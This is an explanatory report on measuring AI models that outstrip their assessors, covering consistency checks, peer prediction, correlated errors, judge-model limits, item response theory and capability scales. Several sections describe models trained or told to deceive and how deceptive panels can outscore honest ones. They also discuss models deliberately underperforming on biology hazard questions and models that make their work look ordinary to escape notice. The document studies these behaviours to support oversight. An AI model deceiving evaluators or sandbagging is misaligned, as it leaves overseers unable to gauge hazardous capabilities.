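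Average inconsistency would be a poor way to compare models' accuracy. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but Gemini's errors were almost twice as large. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent model, yet its average error was about four times its average inconsistency. For a probability near 50%, that error is roughly eight percentage points.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows that more consistent forecasts are not always more accurate. The paper tests several ways of reconciling a GPT-5.1-based forecaster's answers to related questions. Two of these removed every contradiction measured. One adjusted the forecasts mathematically to make them consistent and improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while the other used a language model without special training and made the score 4% worse. The paper's own method, a small model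 trained to weigh the forecaster's written reasoning, left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%. Without access to that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

Developers can also train models to be consistent, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several studies that did this. After such training, passing a consistency check is weaker evidence of anything other than consistency.

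### Scoring a model by what its answers reveal about others

Consistency checks do not distinguish between coherent sets of answers. Peer prediction, a method economists developed for surveys and online reviews, goes further and ranks answers by how well they help predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

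Several models answer the same question. A further model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) is to give the answer it gave. The expert then sees the answer of another participant (the source) and revises the estimate. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The source scores 0.69 if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. Each participant takes both roles in turn, and its result is its average score as a source. The idea is that honest, informative answers reflect facts that also shape other participants' answers, while a lie misleads the expert about them.

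Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The theorem also shows that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher expected score than when everyone is honest. Both results assume that the participants and experts share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, and that each tries to maximise its score.

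Models with different training data are unlikely to share the same beliefs, so a second theorem allows them to differ within limits. It requires *n* participants and *m* experts drawn from the same population, where both numbers are at least

(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

*I* limits how much one answer can reveal about another, *L* limits how far beliefs differ, ε is the most a liar can expect to gain, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *I* = *L* = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and |A| = 4, the guarantee requires 1,474 participants and 1,474 experts. The method may work with far fewer, but an assessor who uses a handful of models has to rely on experiments rather than the proof.

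### How well it detects deception

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

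In a separate test, some participants were told to deceive. A judge model did worse than random guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising result by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on the witness's testimony than one who can, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

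The advantage over judge models disappears when the expert is larger. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
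| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome partly explains the low figures, but not the negative ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The results for deception were also uneven. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest version higher on 80% of questions, while a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%.

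Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. As with debate, an assessor would have to assume that the result also holds for questions beyond her own ability.

### When models make the same mistakes

Comparing models is most informative if they make different mistakes. If they learned the same falsehood from the same websites, their answers help predict one another, so the falsehood gets a good score.

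There is strong evidence that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they picked at random. On another leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models agreed on errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

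Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. More capable models had higher values, so their mistakes overlapped more. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers, so one company's methods are unlikely to explain the trend.

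More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. Ten such models provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which follows from a standard formula:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If the average correlation stayed at 0.21, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the ones an assessor would most want to consult.

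*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors, because they can't foresee every outcome. If two of them both give an event a 50% chance and it happens, they have the same error, although neither made a mistake.

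Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer half the questions in a test correctly, and whether one is right tells us nothing about whether the other is. If they pick the same wrong answer 13% of the times when both are wrong, an answer they agree on has an 89% chance of being right. At the 42% that Kim and colleagues found, the chance is only 70%. On harder questions, agreement can even be evidence against an answer. If each model is right 20% of the time and the 42% rate still holds, an answer they agree on has only a 13% chance of being right, because they agree on wrong answers more often than on right ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate at which all models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

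Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction merely rewards conformity, once with participants from different model families and once with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Small experts still did well at separating honest answers from deceptive ones. This partly answers the objection, but it does not address cases where honest models share a misconception.

Peer prediction can also fail when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert was more resistant to this failure. Filling a panel with copies of one model is therefore risky, because if one copy holds back on hazardous questions, the others probably will too.

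### Does truthfulness show what a model can do?

Peer prediction is meant to reward a model for giving honest and informative answers, so training a model with it could help an assessor elicit what the model knows. But a model's honesty does not establish whether it can carry out an attack. The scores also only rank models against each other, so an assessor might learn that a new model's answers are better than its predecessor's without learning whether either model has reached a capability threshold.

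The scores could still help her look for underperformance. She could give a new model and its predecessor the same written questions in biology and in several harmless subjects. If the new model scored higher in every subject except biology, she would have reason to suspect that it was holding back there. Biology is a promising subject because Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between average scores and average accuracy in biology, but almost none in the humanities.

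However, a model might score badly because it knows more than the others. Suppose most participants share a misconception and the expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the target will repeat it. A source that also repeats it might raise that estimate to 80% and score 0.29, while one that gives the correct but unfamiliar answer might lower it to 40% and score −0.41. In theory, better knowledge should still raise a model's score, because someone who has solved a problem can often guess where others went wrong. But the expert has to make that guess from the answer alone, and a weak expert may notice only that the answer differs from everyone else's.

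A low score in biology could therefore mean that the new model is deliberately underperforming or that it has surpassed the other models. To tell which, the assessor would need correct answers to at least some of the questions, either from a panel of specialists, which would be slow, or from experiments that are safe to run.

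## Can weaker judge models and older tests measure a stronger model?

Specialists label answers slowly, so an assessor might ask them to check a few hundred and let a judge model grade thousands more. She can then compare the two sets of grades on the answers both have checked, measure the judge's bias, and correct for it in the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this method can save at most half the expert labels that would otherwise be needed.

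### What happens without correction

The simplest way to use a judge model is to treat its answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A stronger model that gets those 84 and six more right has a true score of 90, but its measured score is 94 because it also matches the judge on the ten questions both get wrong. A still stronger model that gets those 90 and six more right has a measured score of only 88. The better model scores lower because each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong is counted as a mistake.

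Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions if the graded models are right wherever the judge is right. They found a milder version with real models. Llama 3 70B had 79% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but grading ten leading models from 2024 against its answers badly scrambled their ranking. The pattern of the judge's errors matters more than their number. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, left the ranking almost intact.

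A judge model that agrees with experts 95% of the time can still rank other models wrongly, because it may overrate one by five percentage points and underrate another by five. Without knowing more about its errors, an assessor can rely on its ranking only for models whose scores differ by more than ten points.

### Why correction saves at most half

Suppose a judge marks 80% of 20,000 answers as right. On another 500 answers, it marks 78% as right and specialists mark 85%. The judge was seven points too harsh on those 500, so the assessor raises its 80% to 87%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is not systematically too high or too low. Its precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the true ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most

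1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They also prove that ρ² is at most ½ when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, so an assessor who would have needed 1,000 still needs at least 500, even if the judge grades a million answers.

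The proof holds the accuracy of the judge and the model fixed, and finds which pattern of mistakes by the judge would make its verdicts most informative. In the best case, the judge is exactly as accurate as the model and never passes a wrong answer. Suppose both are right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge flags them all. The judge also makes 100 mistakes, so it flags 100 correct answers too. Half of the 200 flagged answers are therefore correct, and specialists still have to check which ones. The factor here is 1.8, and it approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%.

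A judge reduces the number of labels needed by much less if it makes the same mistakes as the model. On two-option questions, a judge that is wrong wherever the model is wrong marks all of the model's wrong answers as correct. The number of labels needed then falls by a factor of at most 1.125, from 1,000 to 889 at best.

In experiments on MMLU, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot replies, the savings with GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Letting Llama 3.1 405B express its uncertainty instead of committing to one answer increased savings slightly, but they stayed below a factor of two when it graded Claude 3.5, a stronger model. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age.

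This limit depends on judging being about as hard as answering. If a judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of 20, and 50 labels might replace 1,000. A judge could plausibly be that accurate on a task where a program can help it check the result. For a long biological plan, the assessor would first need correct labels to show that her judge was that accurate.

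When the work is above her level, she may be unable to get even the 500 labels. If specialists often reject correct steps because they are unfamiliar, their labels are biased too, and using them to correct the judge reproduces that bias. Dorner and colleagues note that their result applies to any biased grader, including poorly instructed human raters. A large panel of people who are less accurate than the model therefore has the same limit as a judge model.

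### Why easy questions cannot place a strong model

An assessor might avoid new labels altogether by reusing old tests whose answers she already knows. Item response theory shows how much those tests can still reveal. The fuller version of its equation adds a number *a*, called discrimination, for how sharply a question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

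As before, θ is ability, *b* is difficulty and P is the chance of a correct answer. The information that the question gives about ability is

a²P(1 − P)

A question provides the most information when P is 50%, because the assessor then has the most to learn from seeing whether the model succeeds. With *a* = 1, a well-matched question provides 0.25 units of information. If the question is four units too easy, the model answers it correctly 98.2% of the time and the information falls to 0.018 units, about one fourteenth as much.

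The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Fifty well-matched questions give a standard error of 0.28 units. An assessor would need about 700 questions to match that precision if they were four units too easy, and about 37,000 if they were eight units too easy. Using more discriminating questions of the same difficulty doesn't help. A question with *a* = 2 provides four times as much information as one with *a* = 1 when both match the model's ability, but less than a tenth as much when both are four units too easy.

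Errors in the answer key make a stronger model even harder to measure. A model whose ability is four units above the questions' difficulty would get 1.8% of them wrong. If 2% of the key is also wrong, most of the model's answers marked wrong could be correct, and the assessor would have to recheck each one to find out.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough if a program chose each one to suit the model, based on its earlier answers. This cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. But the program can choose only from existing questions, so it has no suitable ones left once a model has passed the hardest.

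An ability estimate also depends on the equation used to calculate it. Jo and Wilson note that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if the questions they fail differ in discrimination. Near the top of a test, where each model makes only a few mistakes, the choice of equation can determine which model appears stronger.

### Reading how a model solved an easy task

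A test produces not only right and wrong answers but also a transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools. Two models that both succeed may have different transcripts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether those differences predict how the models would do on harder tasks.

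The researchers simulated saturation with past models to check the predictions. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as the reference models for the next. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers measured each new model's true ability by applying item response theory to the remaining, harder questions. The prediction methods used only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated question. The main test covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

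The best method was pairwise judging. A judge model from the reference group read two correct transcripts of the same task and decided which came from the more capable model. It read each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. The researchers first compared reference models with each other to learn how the judge's preferences related to known differences in ability:

log-odds of preferring model 1 = k × (θ₁ − θ₂)

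Here *k* is the judge's sensitivity. If *k* is 1 and the judge picks a new model's transcript 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, so the new model is one unit stronger than the reference model. The judge is older and usually weaker than the model it assesses, but it doesn't have to find mistakes or answer a harder question.

As a baseline, the researchers predicted that every new model would have the average ability of the reference models. This gave a mean squared error of 1.37, which pairwise judging reduced to 0.26. The 5.3-fold reduction exaggerates the gain because the errors are squared. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5, and half a unit is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of getting a question right. Three other methods, such as asking a judge to rate one transcript at a time from 1 to 10, had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01.

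The results varied by subject and were worse under a stricter definition of saturation, which required every reference and target model to solve a question. The last two columns of the table give the error of pairwise judging as a share of the baseline's error.

| Subject | Baseline error | Pairwise error | Share of baseline, main test | Share of baseline, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 118% |
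| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 40% |

The last column shows the situation an assessor faces when a test is fully saturated. Transcripts still helped there in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many visible steps. In science, the subject closest to biological hazards, the method did no better than the baseline.

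The baseline was also easy to beat, because it assumed that new models would be no better than old ones. On the study's overall ability estimates, the average coding model gained about 1.2 units between early and late 2025. Adding the same gain again would have overestimated the average model of early 2026 by only about 0.2 units. A simple trend line might therefore have matched part of the method's success in coding, although it wouldn't show which of the new models is strongest.

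When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error roughly tripled in coding and nearly quadrupled in cybersecurity. Outsiders often can't see the reasoning of the leading commercial models. Even without it, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six commercial models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one published example, two models correctly solved a physics problem, and the judge preferred the longer answer because it included a derivation, but didn't notice a slip in that derivation. Across the whole study, length and similar surface features predicted ability poorly, so judges were probably responding to more than those features. But they could still underestimate a strong model that gives terse answers or has learned to make its work look ordinary.

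### When a model works in a new way

The method failed most clearly on the first reasoning models in the study, which appeared in early 2025 and worked through problems at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 predicted the mathematical ability of three ordinary models well, with a mean squared error of 0.24. For five reasoning models the error was 6.20, because the judges underestimated their ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. An error of that size would make a model that solves a task half the time appear to solve it only 5% to 11% of the time.

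The unfamiliar reasoning text explained only part of the error. When the researchers removed that text, the error fell to 3.37, still far higher than for the ordinary models. The judges had learned from older models how a transcript's appearance related to the capability of the model that wrote it, and that relation had changed. Across all eight models, the baseline, which ignores the transcripts, did slightly better than the judges.

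The next model that works in a new way could cause the same failure, and the assessor might not notice. She can test her method by predicting one old model's ability from the others, but all of these models work in the old way. The researchers in the study could see the error only because they had harder questions with known answers, and she has no such questions for a hazardous capability above her level.

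An assessor might still notice that her method no longer applies. In early 2025, a method based on simple features such as length and the number of tool calls produced an error of 578 in mathematics, against a baseline of 3.4. Errors that large suggest that the new transcripts lay far outside the range of the old ones. She can check whether a new model's transcripts do so before she knows anything about its ability. If they do, she should discard the estimate instead of treating a low one as reassuring. This check would miss a model that solves tasks in a new way but writes ordinary-looking transcripts.

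### Ranking a model above every assessor

An assessor can rate models relative to each other without understanding what they do. A chess program that wins often enough against the world champion may be rated 400 Elo points above him. If a second program does as well against the first, it would be rated about 800 points above him, and no human has to explain either program's moves. Peer prediction also ranks models without an answer key, but a rating based on test results has the advantage that somebody has checked the answers.

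*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models that have never taken the same test by using other models' scores. Its equation has the same form as item response theory's, but applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, which corresponds to discrimination. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and both tests have a steepness of 1. A third model scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, so its capability is 1.4 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard one's. Since a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, B is about 2.8 units above A. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in this way. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same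 approach for its regularly updated capabilities index.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which shows that GPT-5 is the stronger model. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear what a capability of about 2.6 means by itself.

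A single rating also doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject. Claude models did better than their ratings predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A developer could give a model extra training in biology, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and barely change its general rating. An assessor of biological hazards therefore needs a rating based on biology tests, but there are fewer results to connect those tests.

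Very hard tests are difficult to place on the scale. Item response theory estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together from the same results, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains. If almost every model fails a test, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason. If the same happened with a test for a hazardous capability, models would seem further from passing it than they were.

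### From a rank to a hazard

To turn a rating into a statement about what a model can do, an assessor has to link it to something concrete. Ho and colleagues linked theirs to METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. The link fits well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. But because it is exponential, an error of only 0.2 units doubles or halves the predicted horizon, and the ten strongest models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other.

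Ho and colleagues also extended the trend. The strongest models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which would take them to about 4.4 by October 2028, equivalent to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend and what might slow it down. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the link between units and time horizons fails so far beyond the data. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can yet check the formula at 17 weeks.

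A link to a specific hazard would be weaker still. Suppose models rated 1, 2 and 3 complete a difficult but checkable laboratory step in 2%, 4% and 8% of attempts. If the success rate keeps doubling with each point, a model rated 6 will succeed 64% of the time. If the log-odds rise in a straight line instead, it will succeed about 43% of the time. Both curves fit the three known results almost equally well. If the remaining failures come from faulty equipment that skill can't overcome, the rate might stay near 8%. The assessor can't tell from a higher rating which of these will happen, and a full hazard may require several such steps.

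Relative ratings are more useful for a model that isn't the strongest. If a new model is rated below an older one in every relevant subject, and the older one has a long record of thorough testing and use, the assessor can argue that the new model probably adds little risk. She can argue this without saying exactly what either model can do, but she has to check that the new model has no special training or tools that its rating doesn't reflect. She can't make this argument for a model rated above all earlier ones.

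Testing more often reduces how far an assessor has to extrapolate. In the saturation study's science tests, the mean squared error was 0.14 for models one half-year away from the reference models and 0.59 for models two half-years away. That is a good reason to keep recent, well-measured models as references, but doing so would not have prevented the failure with reasoning models, which happened within a single half-year.
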